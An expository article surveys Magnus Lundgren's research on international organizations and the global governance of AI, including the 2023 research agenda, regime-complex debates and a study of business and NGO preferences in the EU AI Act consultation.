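# Magnus Lundgren on the global governance of AI and international institutions

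## From international organizations to AI: Lundgren's career and research

Magnus Lundgren is a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden who studies international organizations and the negotiations inside them. Since 2021, part of this work has examined who makes rules for artificial intelligence (AI) above the national level, what companies and citizens want from those rules, and whether anyone has the right to make them. He has done almost all of this AI research with others, most often Jonas Tallberg, a professor of political science at Stockholm University. The main results are a research agenda from 2023, a 2024 study of what companies and other groups wanted from the European Union's AI Act, and a 2026 survey experiment with citizens of seven countries.

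### The basic concepts

Global governance is the broadest term these studies use. Furendal and Lundgren (2026), in *Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to all the formal and informal arrangements through which states and others act together beyond the nation state. In Lundgren's own studies it mostly means global or regional rule-making. One example is the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries, chaired by Japan, agreed in 2023 on principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

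An international organization is a standing body that several states have set up. In *Introducing the Intergovernmental Policy Output Dataset (IPOD)*, Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues (2023) require at least three member states and a permanent secretariat or something like one. They leave out the G7 because it has no such bureaucracy, although its members take part in global governance. The United Nations (UN) qualifies, and it now works on AI. Its Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), for instance, is a short brief on how to check claims about the most capable AI models. The EU also qualifies, though it has unusual power over its members.

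Non-state actors include companies, business associations, campaign groups, trade unions and universities. OpenAI is one, and so is a consumer group that lobbies the EU over the AI Act.

The AI Act is hard law, which means it legally binds those it addresses. In *Flip or Flop?*, Larsson and Hildén (2025) describe the Act's two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, with extra obligations in the upper tier for companies whose models pose a "systemic risk". UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI is soft law. The member states adopted it, but a government that ignores it breaks no legal obligation.

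### From the UN to the university

Lundgren chose political science because it looked like the best preparation for a job at the UN, he recalled in the University of Gothenburg interview *Magnus Lundgren, Senior Lecturer*. He studied at Uppsala and then at Harvard, where he completed a master's degree in public policy in 2007. During his studies he spent a summer in the UN's disarmament office. From 2007 to 2010 he was a policy advisor in the office of the UN's resident coordinator in Dhaka, Bangladesh, working on political affairs and support for democracy.

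Lundgren then completed a doctorate at Stockholm University in 2014. His thesis examined how international organizations' instruments for ending civil wars developed and how well those instruments work. In *Curriculum Vitae*, Tallberg (2026) lists Lundgren among the doctoral students he supervised and, for 2014 to 2019, among the postdoctoral researchers he mentored. The two therefore worked together before they began their joint studies of AI. Lundgren moved to Gothenburg in 2021.

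Lundgren was also part-time deputy director of a centre for multilateral negotiations in Hamburg for eight years while holding his academic posts. He and colleagues there wrote advice on how to run negotiations, both for the German government before a UN climate conference and for Argentina before a World Trade Organization meeting.

When asked why his research matters, Lundgren said that international organizations are at the centre of problems such as climate change, trade and security, and that he wants to know whether they work effectively and legitimately. In the AI studies, he and his co-authors ask the same two questions about a newer subject, using methods they had already tried elsewhere.

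### What international organizations decide, and when they respond

For the policy output dataset, nine research assistants read and hand-coded 36,987 separate acts that 13 international organizations adopted between 1980 and 2015. The organizations all have broad mandates and include the UN, the EU, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. For each act, the coders recorded the topic, the function (such as regulating conduct, distributing resources or declaring a position), whether the act was legally binding, and whom it addressed. They classified a 1994 Security Council resolution that imposed an arms embargo on Rwanda as binding, and the Council's 2011 statement welcoming the end of Osama bin Laden as non-binding. When three coders independently classified a random sample, they agreed in 81 percent of cases on average.

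The clearest trend is a shift toward soft law, meaning acts that carry no legal obligation. The share of binding acts fell from more than 80 percent in the 1980s to 52 percent in the years from 2000 on. The EU raises these percentages considerably, because it adopted more acts than the other twelve organizations combined and relies mainly on binding ones. But the share also falls when Lundgren and colleagues exclude the EU. Total output kept growing over the period, which gives little support to the common view that multilateral cooperation fell into general crisis after 2010.

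In the same data, only about a tenth of the acts addressed anyone other than the organization's member states and its own bureaucracy. Only the UN regularly addressed private actors, in about one act out of seven, probably because the Security Council deals with rebel groups. This matters for AI because private companies build most advanced systems. Judging by this record, an international organization that wants to change what those companies do will usually have to work through its member states. Lundgren and colleagues suggest that some acts addressed to states may ultimately be aimed at the conduct of firms or other private bodies. The data stop in 2015, before most AI rule-making began, so they show only how these organizations tended to act before they turned to AI.

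In *When are international organizations responsive to policy problems?* (2023), Lundgren, Tallberg, Squatrito and Sommerer compared the policy decisions of eight organizations with the course of armed conflict between 1980 and 2015. They tested whether the severity of the problem, dependence, or differences in power best explained the organizations' responses. Severity explained the responses best, and a closer study of the UN Security Council, with more detailed data, gave the same result.

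This finding is fairly hopeful for anyone who expects international organizations to take up new problems, since a sceptic would have predicted that power decides which problems they address. How far it applies to AI is doubtful, because the article is about wars, whose severity observers can see while they last. Much of the concern about AI is about future harm, and governments disagree over how likely it is. An organization that responds well to visibly severe problems may still respond late to a risk.

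### Who gets their way in negotiations

The second line of earlier work concerns bargaining. During the euro crisis, newspapers and scholars assumed that Germany dictated the terms. In *Bargaining success in the reform of the Eurozone*, Lundgren, Bailer and colleagues tested that assumption on the reforms of 2010 to 2015. Their data cover the positions of 28 member states on 39 contested issues, with each position scored from 0 to 100. They measured a state's bargaining success on an issue as 100 minus the distance between its position and the outcome.

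One issue was whether the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had to take part in rescue programmes. Finland wanted this as a rule (100), Spain preferred to decide case by case (50), and France wanted no IMF role (0). The negotiators settled on IMF involvement as the general principle (100), so Finland scored 100, Spain 50 and France 0.

Across all the issues the average score was 60.8, and most states fell between 55 and 75. Germany, France and Italy were among the five least successful. The size of a state's economy did not help it, but a position near the average did. A state 20 points away from the average could expect a result about 6 points worse than a state at the average. Agreement with the European Commission, which drafts most EU legislation, helped far more. States on the Commission's side ended up 38 points closer to what they wanted than the others did. Dellmuth, Lundgren and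 Tallberg kept to the main conclusion in a later report for policy-makers, *State Interests and Bargaining Power in the Reform of the Eurozone*.

Lundgren and colleagues give reasons why this does not quite mean that Germany was weak. Their measure covers only issues that were negotiated. Germany helped keep a Greek exit from the euro off the agenda, and its resistance kept common eurozone bonds off it too. Large states also tended to take extreme positions, so any compromise looks like a defeat for them. When the researchers instead measured how far each state had pulled the outcome towards its own position, compared with what a simple model would predict, Germany came first.

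Findings also differ on whether financial pressure affected the bargaining. Lundgren and colleagues found that interest rates and budget deficits had no consistent effect. Bailer and Finke, in *Crisis bargaining in the European Union* (2019), used the same data but accounted for the links between issues. They found that market pressure mattered a good deal at the height of the crisis and weakened the debtor countries. Stefanie Bailer co-wrote both articles, so the disagreement has more to do with the models than with rival groups of researchers. Still, the later result suggests that countries such as Greece and Portugal did less well than the averages, which show gains spread evenly, would imply.

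Lundgren has since applied this approach to AI. His CV lists an unfinished paper with Tallberg and the Stockholm doctoral student Johannes Geith on member states' bargaining success in the AI Act negotiations. The 2024 study of the Act also starts from preferences, in this case those of companies and other non-state actors.

### The AI projects

The move into AI began with a grant of 6 million Swedish kronor (SEK) from the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation for 2021 to 2024. Tallberg led the project and Lundgren was co-leader. According to the project's page, Stockholm University's *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers set out to study what the emerging international rules on AI look like, why they take that form, and what they mean for justice and democracy. They planned to examine these questions in the areas of weapons, law enforcement and the labour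 market.

The publications followed the questions more closely than the areas. Besides the study of the AI Act, the page lists several articles by the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal on legitimacy and democracy, and legal work by Mark Klamberg on warfare and on personal data in law enforcement. No title on the page is about the labour market. Six members of the group co-wrote the 2023 research agenda in the same period. Of the 37 peer-reviewed articles in Lundgren's CV of late 2025, three are about AI, and Tallberg and Geith co-authored all three.

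Two newer projects concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Lundgren co-leads the first, "Politics of Verification in Frontier AI Governance". It received a start-up grant of SEK 180,000 from the Wallenberg foundation in 2025, about a thirtieth of the earlier sum. Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement do what they promised. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on verification, since a state will hesitate to accept limits if it cannot tell whether its rivals observe them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants methods that are visible and trusted but also confidential. These demands conflict, and deciding how much access to give inspectors is both a political and a technical choice.

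Lundgren leads the second project, "Governing Frontier AI", with funding from Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish foundation for research in the humanities and social sciences. Neither project has a public description of its research questions beyond the title. The CV and an early 2026 University of Gothenburg staff profile, *Magnus Lundgren*, list no publications on verification, frontier AI, how the staff of international organizations use AI, or large language models in research and teaching.

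Lundgren is a member of a working group on AI governance led by the peace researcher Sophia Hatz. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2025), a centre for research on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, announced the group in January 2025. According to Uppsala University's *International AI Governance*, the group studies how AI affects the risk of nuclear conflict, which lessons from arms control and other parts of nuclear governance apply to governing AI, and whether AI could help to verify disarmament. The group's work overlaps in subject with the verification grant, though Uppsala does not connect the two.

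### The 2026 Handbook

Lundgren's broadest work on AI is an edited book, the *Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Furendal and Lundgren 2026), which has 24 chapters by political scientists, lawyers, philosophers and others. Some chapters cover the United States and China, Japan, and the EU AI Act. Others cover technology companies, technical standards, and the position of the "global majority", the countries outside the rich West. Autonomous weapons and the future of work, two of the three areas from the Wallenberg project, each have a chapter. Hatz contributes a chapter on the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, and Geith one on the AI regime complex, the partly overlapping institutions that deal with AI without any central authority over them.

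The editors divide the contributions into empirical and normative ones. The empirical chapters describe and explain existing arrangements. For example, in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) analyses how states have dealt with AI as a general-purpose technology through multilateral cooperation. The normative chapters use ethics and political philosophy to judge these arrangements. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, Erman and Furendal (2026) ask what a legitimate authority over AI should control, who should have a say in it, and how it should come about. They criticise the debate for focusing on ethical principles for AI and largely neglecting the right to rule.

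The two kinds of work depend on each other more than the division suggests. Nobody can judge whether an institution has a right to rule without knowing what it does and who makes its decisions. Tallberg (2026) starts *Theorizing global AI governance* from the point that researchers must decide what counts as global AI governance before they describe its arrangements.

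## The 2023 research agenda: describing, explaining and judging global AI governance

When the Wallenberg project began in 2021, political scientists had written far more about particular uses of AI, such as weapons, than about the international rules for it. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in International Studies Review, six members of the project set out what the field should study (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues 2023). They ask what rules exist, why the rules look as they do, and how to judge them, but report few new findings.

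### Why AI calls for rules across borders

The authors give two reasons. First, AI can do harm across borders. They give the example of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. A state with loose rules on such weapons may gain an edge, and others may then loosen their own rules to keep up. Second, AI developers operate across borders. Google, Meta and the Chinese drone maker DJI work under many governments at once, so each government's rules cover only part of what they do.

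The first reason also helps explain why agreement is hard. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that a level playing field could be in every party's interest, but a state that expects to win the race has little reason to want one. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI is especially prone to this problem because governments see it as a source of economic and military advantage. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation.

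Tallberg and colleagues use an inventory kept by the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, to show that international rule-making has grown. The inventory lists 166 AI initiatives from international organizations and 154 from national authorities for 2015 to 2021. International organizations overtook national authorities in 2020.

Not much follows from this narrow lead. The totals count a vague declaration the same as a binding law, and they don't show whether any company or public agency changed its behaviour. The result also depends on whose count is used. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had recorded more than 700 national AI policy initiatives by 2021, over four times the Council of Europe's figure. The two lists probably define an initiative differently, but national governments would be far ahead if the comparison used the OECD's number.

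### Describing the rules

According to Tallberg and colleagues, new international rules on AI can arise in three ways. States can reinterpret existing rules. For example, the laws of war require armies to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. Lawyers can apply these principles to autonomous weapons without changing any treaty. States can also amend an existing text, as in 2015, when they amended the 1968 Vienna road traffic convention to cover automated vehicles. Finally, they can write new rules, such as the EU AI Act, which was still a proposal when the article appeared. Reinterpretation is the quickest route because it needs no new negotiation, but it leaves each state free to prefer its own reading.

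The authors then propose five dimensions for classifying the rules. They call their own placement of AI governance, in the last column, preliminary.

| Dimension | One end | Other end | AI governance in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical | Rules for all uses of AI, such as the OECD principles | Rules for one use, such as a possible protocol on autonomous weapons | Both |
| Centralized or decentralized | One authoritative body, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) is for trade | Parallel, overlapping bodies, as for the environment | Heavily decentralized |
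| Hard or soft law | The EU AI Act | Ethical principles and guidelines | Mostly soft |
| Public or private | Product liability law | Technical standards from engineers' associations | Mostly public |
| Military or non-military | UN talks on autonomous weapons | Civilian rules such as the EU AI Act | Both |

Some of these categories overlap in practice. Technical standards are private and voluntary, but a legislator can make them binding by writing them into law. Roberts and colleagues note that the draft AI Act relied on standards bodies to settle questions that involve value judgments.

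Tallberg and colleagues conclude from this survey that a regime complex governs AI. Each regime in it is a set of principles, rules and procedures. Of the five dimensions, only centralization supports this conclusion, because a single world body could also issue soft, horizontal and public rules. AI governance is a complex because UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU and others all make rules on AI, and none of them has authority over the others.

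The label is useful because researchers already know something about how regime complexes behave in other fields. Old rules shape new ones. Governments and companies choose whichever forum suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. Contradictions appear between rules that different bodies negotiated separately. The authors leave open whether the same happens with AI and treat the question as a research priority.

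The label also implies that AI is one issue. Roberts and colleagues doubt this, and describe AI as a set of loosely connected problems. They see no harm if diplomats discussing autonomous weapons ignore engineers writing risk management standards for businesses, but when several organizations each draw up general AI principles without coordinating, governments and companies are left with competing texts. They call the AI regime complex "weak" because its members mostly work separately, despite some links such as the G7's use of OECD work.

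### Explaining them

Tallberg and colleagues do not explain the regime complex themselves. They show how three established kinds of theory would approach it.

Theories of power would predict that the rules follow the wishes of the strongest players, here the United States, China and the EU. The EU, for example, hopes to use the size of its market to turn the AI Act into a world standard, as it did with its data protection law. These theories also suggest comparing AI with nuclear weapons. The authors cite Matthijs Maas, who concludes from this comparison that institutions might slow the spread of military AI. But they also cite Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy and stress the mistrust that states would have to overcome first.

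Interest-based theories start from problems that states want to solve together but cannot solve easily, perhaps because they lack information about each other or doubt each other's promises. One would then expect an institution's design to fit the problem, with inspections where states fear cheating and much lighter arrangements where everyone gains from compatible standards. When the article appeared, nobody had systematically examined how far states' interests explain existing AI institutions.

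Theories of ideas would predict that international rules grow out of norms that societies already hold and that campaigners spread. Tallberg and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena as evidence of considerable convergence between countries. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) conclude from the same comparison that the 84 guidelines shared a few principles but differed widely on what those principles meant. The second reading fits later events better. Roberts and colleagues point out that all G20 members endorse fairness in AI, yet the EU applies that principle by banning some uses of facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity.

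The article identifies where each of the three explanations may need revision, though it offers no test to distinguish between them. Most theories of power are based on cases in which Western states dominated, but China is now a leading AI power. Theories of interest must account for a technology with a few rich producers and many users. Theories of ideas may have to consider networks of programmers, whose expertise has given them influence over norms.

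The authors also pose four questions about companies, campaign groups and other non-state actors:

- What do they want from the rules?
- Do the institutions let them in?
- Who actually takes part?
- Do they influence the result?

Early evidence suggested that the OECD and the EU were fairly open. But access is of little use to groups that cannot afford to participate, and research on other fields has linked participation to money. Participation also does not guarantee influence. In 2020, the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded with campaigners and academics, because it concluded that the partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith took up the first of the four questions in their 2024 study of the AI Act.

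### Judging them

Tallberg and colleagues choose two ideals, justice and democracy, for the normative half of the agenda. Justice concerns how benefits and burdens should be distributed, and democracy concerns who should hold political power over whom. Each can apply to how decisions come about (procedure) or to what they lead to (outcome), which gives four combinations.

Justice in procedure is the more familiar kind. A program that predicts which prisoners will reoffend, or sorts job applications, is unjust in this sense if it treats similar people differently because of the group they belong to. Justice in outcome concerns who gains and loses from AI across the world economy. If automation eliminates some workers' jobs and the profits go elsewhere, making the program unbiased would not fix that. The remedy might lie in trade rules or ways of sharing profits rather than in rules about AI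 itself.

Democratic procedure requires that people affected by AI rules have a say in making them, through consultation or representation. Democratic outcomes include accountability and responsiveness, for instance when the public can read an institution's documents or marginalized groups can make themselves heard. Tallberg and colleagues find two of the four combinations neglected: the just distribution of AI's benefits and burdens, and democratic procedure in making AI rules.

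The scheme is not entirely consistent. The example of the biased program concerns how an AI system treats people, whereas the democratic examples concern how institutions make rules. The authors partly connect the two by asking whether a fairer distribution of influence over AI governance would lead to fairer results. It is also odd to classify accountability as an outcome, since public access to documents is a matter of procedure. The authors do acknowledge that procedure and outcome depend on each other, and they criticise the OECD and UNESCO texts for listing values such as participation and transparency without explaining how they connect.

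Erman and Furendal, two of the six authors, have developed the point about procedure furthest, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024). They object that people often treat AI governance as good if it prevents bad effects and produces good ones. In their view, this overlooks political legitimacy, which requires at least a democratic minimum. In an example from the 2023 article, both Google and the EU state that AI should not reinforce biases. The content is nearly the same, but it may matter a great deal for legitimacy which of them adopts the rule and what gives it the authority to do so.

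Erman and Furendal conclude that much of existing global AI governance lacks properties it needs to be legitimate. They add that handing certain decisions to AI systems would make governance less legitimate, presumably even if the systems decided well. Their conclusion assumes that global institutions must meet a democratic minimum. Someone who thinks the consent of states is enough would judge existing governance less harshly. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they accept that who should have a say, and over what, depends on why one values democracy.

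Legitimacy here has its normative sense, an institution's right to rule. Political scientists also use the word in a sociological sense, for people's belief that an institution has that right. The two can differ, since citizens may trust an institution that nobody can hold to account or reject one with impeccable procedures. Surveys can measure only the belief, so the later study of citizens in seven countries cannot establish whether an institution has the right to rule.

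### What has changed since 2023

Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg have followed up the claim about a regime complex with data in *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence*. Lundgren's CV listed the article as forthcoming in late 2025, and Guey and colleagues still cited it as a forthcoming working paper in June 2026. According to Guey and colleagues' summary, it codes more than a hundred institutions and finds no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. Geith's conference paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, does a similar analysis with data from 2015 to 2024, according to its abstract. It measures a complex by its scale (roughly, how many institutions there are), diversity (how much they differ), density (how much they overlap) and hierarchy (whether some stand above others).

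The 2023 description is therefore still accurate about decentralization. Given the concentration in Europe, however, the large number of institutions does not mean that most of the world takes part. Natorski cites a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, which counted hundreds of guides and frameworks but found none that was global, comprehensive and representative. Only a few states participate continuously in the most important initiatives.

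The authors' finding that AI rules are mostly soft needs more revision. Besides the EU AI Act, there is now a treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in 2024, and states that ratify it must implement it in their domestic law. Roberts and colleagues, who wrote while it was still a draft, thought it more promising than the voluntary initiatives. But they warned that states have usually been slow to ratify Council of Europe conventions, and that countries that had no part in drafting earlier ones have refused to join them.

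In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is separate from the Scientific Advisory Board that wrote the brief on verification. The two bodies give the regime complex a general forum on AI that is open to all states, which it lacked in 2023, but neither has authority over the other institutions. In *AI Has a New Global Referee*, an article on the panel, Rondeaux (2026) stresses that governments and international organizations are still early in their discussion of global rules.

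The five dimensions of 2023 do not capture one newer development, a division over who may join and what the institutions are for. In July 2025 China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with its seat in Shanghai. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared it with fourteen other institutions and agreements. They scored each for its emphasis on several principles, from 0 to 1, and combined the scores:

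orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU AI Act scores −2, the Council of Europe convention −1.5, the UN's two new bodies 0 and the Chinese proposal +2. The paper finds that no established multilateral body both admits every state without a test of political values and centres its agenda on development.

The researchers based the scores on their own judgment, did not test whether other coders would agree, and compared a founding announcement with finished legal texts. The second axis of their map is how widely an institution admits members, but openness already counts towards the first axis, so the two may be linked partly because of how they are defined. As of June 2026 the organization had a name, a host city and a purpose, but no published rules on who pays or who decides. Still, the proposal shows why the three kinds of explanation are hard to separate.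 A theorist of power would see a rising state challenging Western institutions, a theorist of interests would point to poorer countries' need for access to AI, and a theorist of ideas would notice the emphasis on sovereignty.

### One central institution or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw on the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to consider whether states should replace this web of bodies with a central one. They give some of the best arguments for a central institution but do not recommend one.

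They argue that a central body has more power than scattered institutions. The WTO, for example, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Scattered institutions can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, long encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, although they are potent greenhouse gases. Attending many forums also costs more than attending one, which hurts poor countries and campaign groups most.

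But central institutions are slow to build and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, while the trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and it faces a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership, because the states that lead in AI may be the least willing to accept limits. Powerful states have used forum shopping to get around weaker ones, but campaigners also used it to win a ban on landmines when talks in the usual forum stalled.

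Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, while a bad one would be "a fate worse than fragmentation". In the meantime, they want researchers to monitor whether existing institutions contradict each other or coordinate, and whether they fill gaps.

Roberts and colleagues more firmly favour strengthening existing institutions. They reject the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material, because AI is harder to define, spreads through every sector and lacks the same physical bottlenecks. The IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, when states agreed on the danger in a way they do not with AI. Roberts and colleagues want existing bodies to share information and align their goals around expert advice. They thought a UN body would be desirable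 for that advice but doubted that states would manage to create one, so they suggested the OECD as a stopgap. The UN's new panel has since partly resolved that doubt. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published by the American think tank in February 2025, likewise calls consolidation premature and prefers a network of coalitions.

Their main precedent is climate policy, which they say advanced once governments stopped relying on a single comprehensive agreement after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009. *Governing in Complexity*, a report on how overlapping institutions work, draws nearly the opposite lesson from climate policy, finding that such institutions are most robust when there is a hierarchy among them and the major states agree on overall goals. The two accounts are compatible if local and private initiatives work best beneath a common framework, but AI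 has no such framework yet. UNESCO's recommendation shows the consequence. By March 2023, fewer than a quarter of the 193 states that adopted it had worked with UNESCO on putting its policy tools into practice.

The claim about bottlenecks is also open to challenge. Cihon and colleagues observed in 2020 that a few suppliers control most computing power and expertise, and that rules on computing power would affect almost every use of AI. If so, an agency with a narrow task, such as monitoring the chips behind the most capable models, is more plausible than a regulator for AI in general. It would still need the consent of the United States and China. Cihon and colleagues warn that the real obstacle may be geopolitical, in which case a new institution would only add complexity.

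## What companies and other groups wanted from the EU AI Act

The 2023 research agenda included the question of what companies, campaign groups and other non-state actors want from AI rules. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) answered it for the EU AI Act in *AI regulation in the European Union*, using replies to a public consultation that the European Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the Act. Businesses worried less about AI than other groups and wanted looser rules, but most respondents in every group considered binding requirements important.

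### Why business should want looser rules

The authors use each group's basic goal and circumstances to predict what it should want, then check the predictions against the replies. They assume that the main conflict over AI rules falls on a single scale, from leaving the most room for innovation to best protecting people's safety and rights. They concede that the relationship between innovation and protection may be more complicated, since regulation can also help companies by making the market predictable. But their argument requires only that the participants see a trade-off, and the Commission, the Council of the EU (where national governments negotiate) and the European Parliament all discussed the Act in those terms.

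Companies exist to make money, and business associations protect their members' commercial interests. Looser rules would give European firms more freedom to develop AI and compete with American and Chinese rivals. Lundgren and his co-authors therefore expect business to worry less about possible harms and to prefer looser rules, though not to reject regulation altogether. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called for regulation, and the roughly 150 executives who protested against the Parliament's version of the Act in June 2023 asked for laxer rules. Campaign groups mainly pursue values, research institutes pursue knowledge, and trade unions defend wages and jobs, so these groups are expected to put more weight on protection.

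The paper also argues that a strong commercial AI sector should widen the gap between business and everyone else in a country. Firms there are better placed to profit from a common European market, while campaigners and unions have probably already come across AI's problems. The reasoning about business is less convincing. Leading firms can also gain from strict rules if their weaker rivals cannot afford to comply, and the paper does not explain why this motive should matter less.

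### The consultation and the measures

In early 2020 the Commission published a White Paper setting out options for a law on AI. Anyone could comment online between 20 February and 14 June. Of the 1,216 replies, the study excluded 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, leaving 505.

Companies and business associations sent 201 of the replies, NGOs and consumer organizations 109, and universities and research institutes 85. The other 110 came from a mixed category that includes trade unions and also public authorities, even though the study is about non-state actors. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith 2023), an earlier version of the article, also breaks the replies down by country. Belgium accounts for 129, since many lobby groups have offices in Brussels.

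The authors built two scores from the questionnaire, each the plain average of six answers on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"):

- **Concern** covers the risks that AI may endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make it harder for injured people to get compensation, or be inaccurate.
- **Preferred strictness** covers mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and clear liability and safety rules.

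To measure the strength of each country's AI sector, they took the commercial part of the Global AI Index, a ranking by the media company Tortoise. It combines 17 indicators, such as the number of AI companies per head and the funding of start-ups. They then estimated a linear regression, here for concern:

concern = a + b × business + c × sector + d × (business × sector)

"Business" is 1 for a company or business association and 0 for anyone else, and "sector" runs from 0 to 10. The term d measures how much the gap between business and the others changes with each one-point rise in the sector score. The authors estimated the same equation for strictness and allowed for the possibility that respondents from the same country resemble each other.

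### What the groups wanted

The average was 4.3 for concern and 4.5 for strictness, both close to the maximum. The groups differed as follows:

| Group | Concern | Preferred strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer organizations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business respondents scored about half a point below the others on concern, and the gap was somewhat smaller on strictness. Both gaps remained when the authors analysed each question separately, accounted for differences between countries, added respondents from outside the EU or left out those based in Belgium. But the type of respondent explains less than a fifth of the variation in either score, so respondents of the same type often disagreed.

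In the earlier version, businesses differed most from universities over AI whose actions nobody can explain (0.60 points) and least over safety (0.24). Among the requirements, the gap was largest for human oversight (0.55) and smallest for information about a system's purpose (0.23).

The regression table in the earlier version makes it possible to work out the effect of a strong AI sector. With its rounded figures, the equation for concern is:

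concern = 4.37 − 0.30 × business + 0.03 × sector − 0.06 × (business × sector)

In a country with a sector score of 0, the equation predicts 4.37 for a non-business group and 4.07 for a business, a gap of 0.30. At a score of 10, it predicts 4.67 and 3.77, a gap of 0.90. The gap triples from one end of the scale to the other, but between countries that score 3 and 6 it grows only from 0.48 to 0.66.

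The same calculation for strictness gives a gap that grows from 0.21 to 0.81. This result is less certain because the estimate of d, which is −0.06 in both equations, is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level for concern but not for strictness. Tallberg and colleagues nevertheless count both expectations as confirmed. Their data support the claim that a strong AI industry divides opinion about risks more strongly than they support the claim that it divides opinion about rules.

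The paper also compares technology companies and their associations with other businesses. The technology group scored 0.4 points lower on concern, but this difference is significant only at the looser 10 percent level. The two groups' scores on strictness, 4.06 and 4.22, were statistically indistinguishable. The paper suggests that technology companies accept equally strict rules because they want a predictable market. However, only about fifty of the respondents were in technology, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference.

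### How much the replies can tell

The study's theory is about a trade-off between requirements and innovation, but respondents only rated how important each requirement was. They were not asked how much innovation they would give up for it. They could therefore give a 5 without giving up anything, which may be why most groups outside business came close to the maximum.

Respondents who give the same score can also want opposite things. Businesses rated clear liability and safety rules highest of the six requirements, at about 4.4, yet they were least concerned, at about 3.6, that AI might make it harder for injured people to get compensation. The Computer & Communication Industry Association Europe wrote that strict liability "would have a chilling effect on innovation". A company may want clear liability rules in order to have clear limits on what it has to pay. The written comments are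 more informative than the scores on this point. Businesses generally asked for fewer mandatory requirements and more self-regulation, while PICUM, an NGO that works on behalf of undocumented migrants, wanted a trusted outsider to check compliance.

Respondents also chose to take part, and nobody has a full list of the organizations with a stake in AI, so the authors cannot tell how typical their sample is. Earlier studies disagree on whether business is over-represented in Commission consultations, but some find that it is, especially on technical subjects. The authors see no serious imbalance in their sample but are cautious about applying the results to organizations that did not reply. Having too many businesses in the sample would distort the overall averages more than the comparison between groups. That comparison would be skewed if, for instance, only the most worried NGOs had answered.

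The article treats the answers as sincere, as earlier research on lobbying has done, and does not test this. But it also cites a press report that OpenAI lobbied the EU to weaken the Act while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation, which is a reason for doubt. The real gap is wider than half a point if companies sound more supportive in public than they are, and narrower if NGOs exaggerate their fears to push the Commission further.

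The consultation closed more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. The authors acknowledge that the debate has moved on, but they chose this consultation because it was the broadest and drew the most replies. None of its twelve questions is specifically about general-purpose models, which became one of the most disputed parts of the Act. Business views on that issue seem to fit the pattern in the consultation. In *To regulate or not regulate generative AI* (2023), the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv warned against disproportionate rules made in response to the "ChatGPT storm". According to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, France and Germany opposed rules on general-purpose models late in the talks and cited domestic companies such as Mistral. Their position resembles the study's argument about strong AI sectors, but the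 study did not examine governments.

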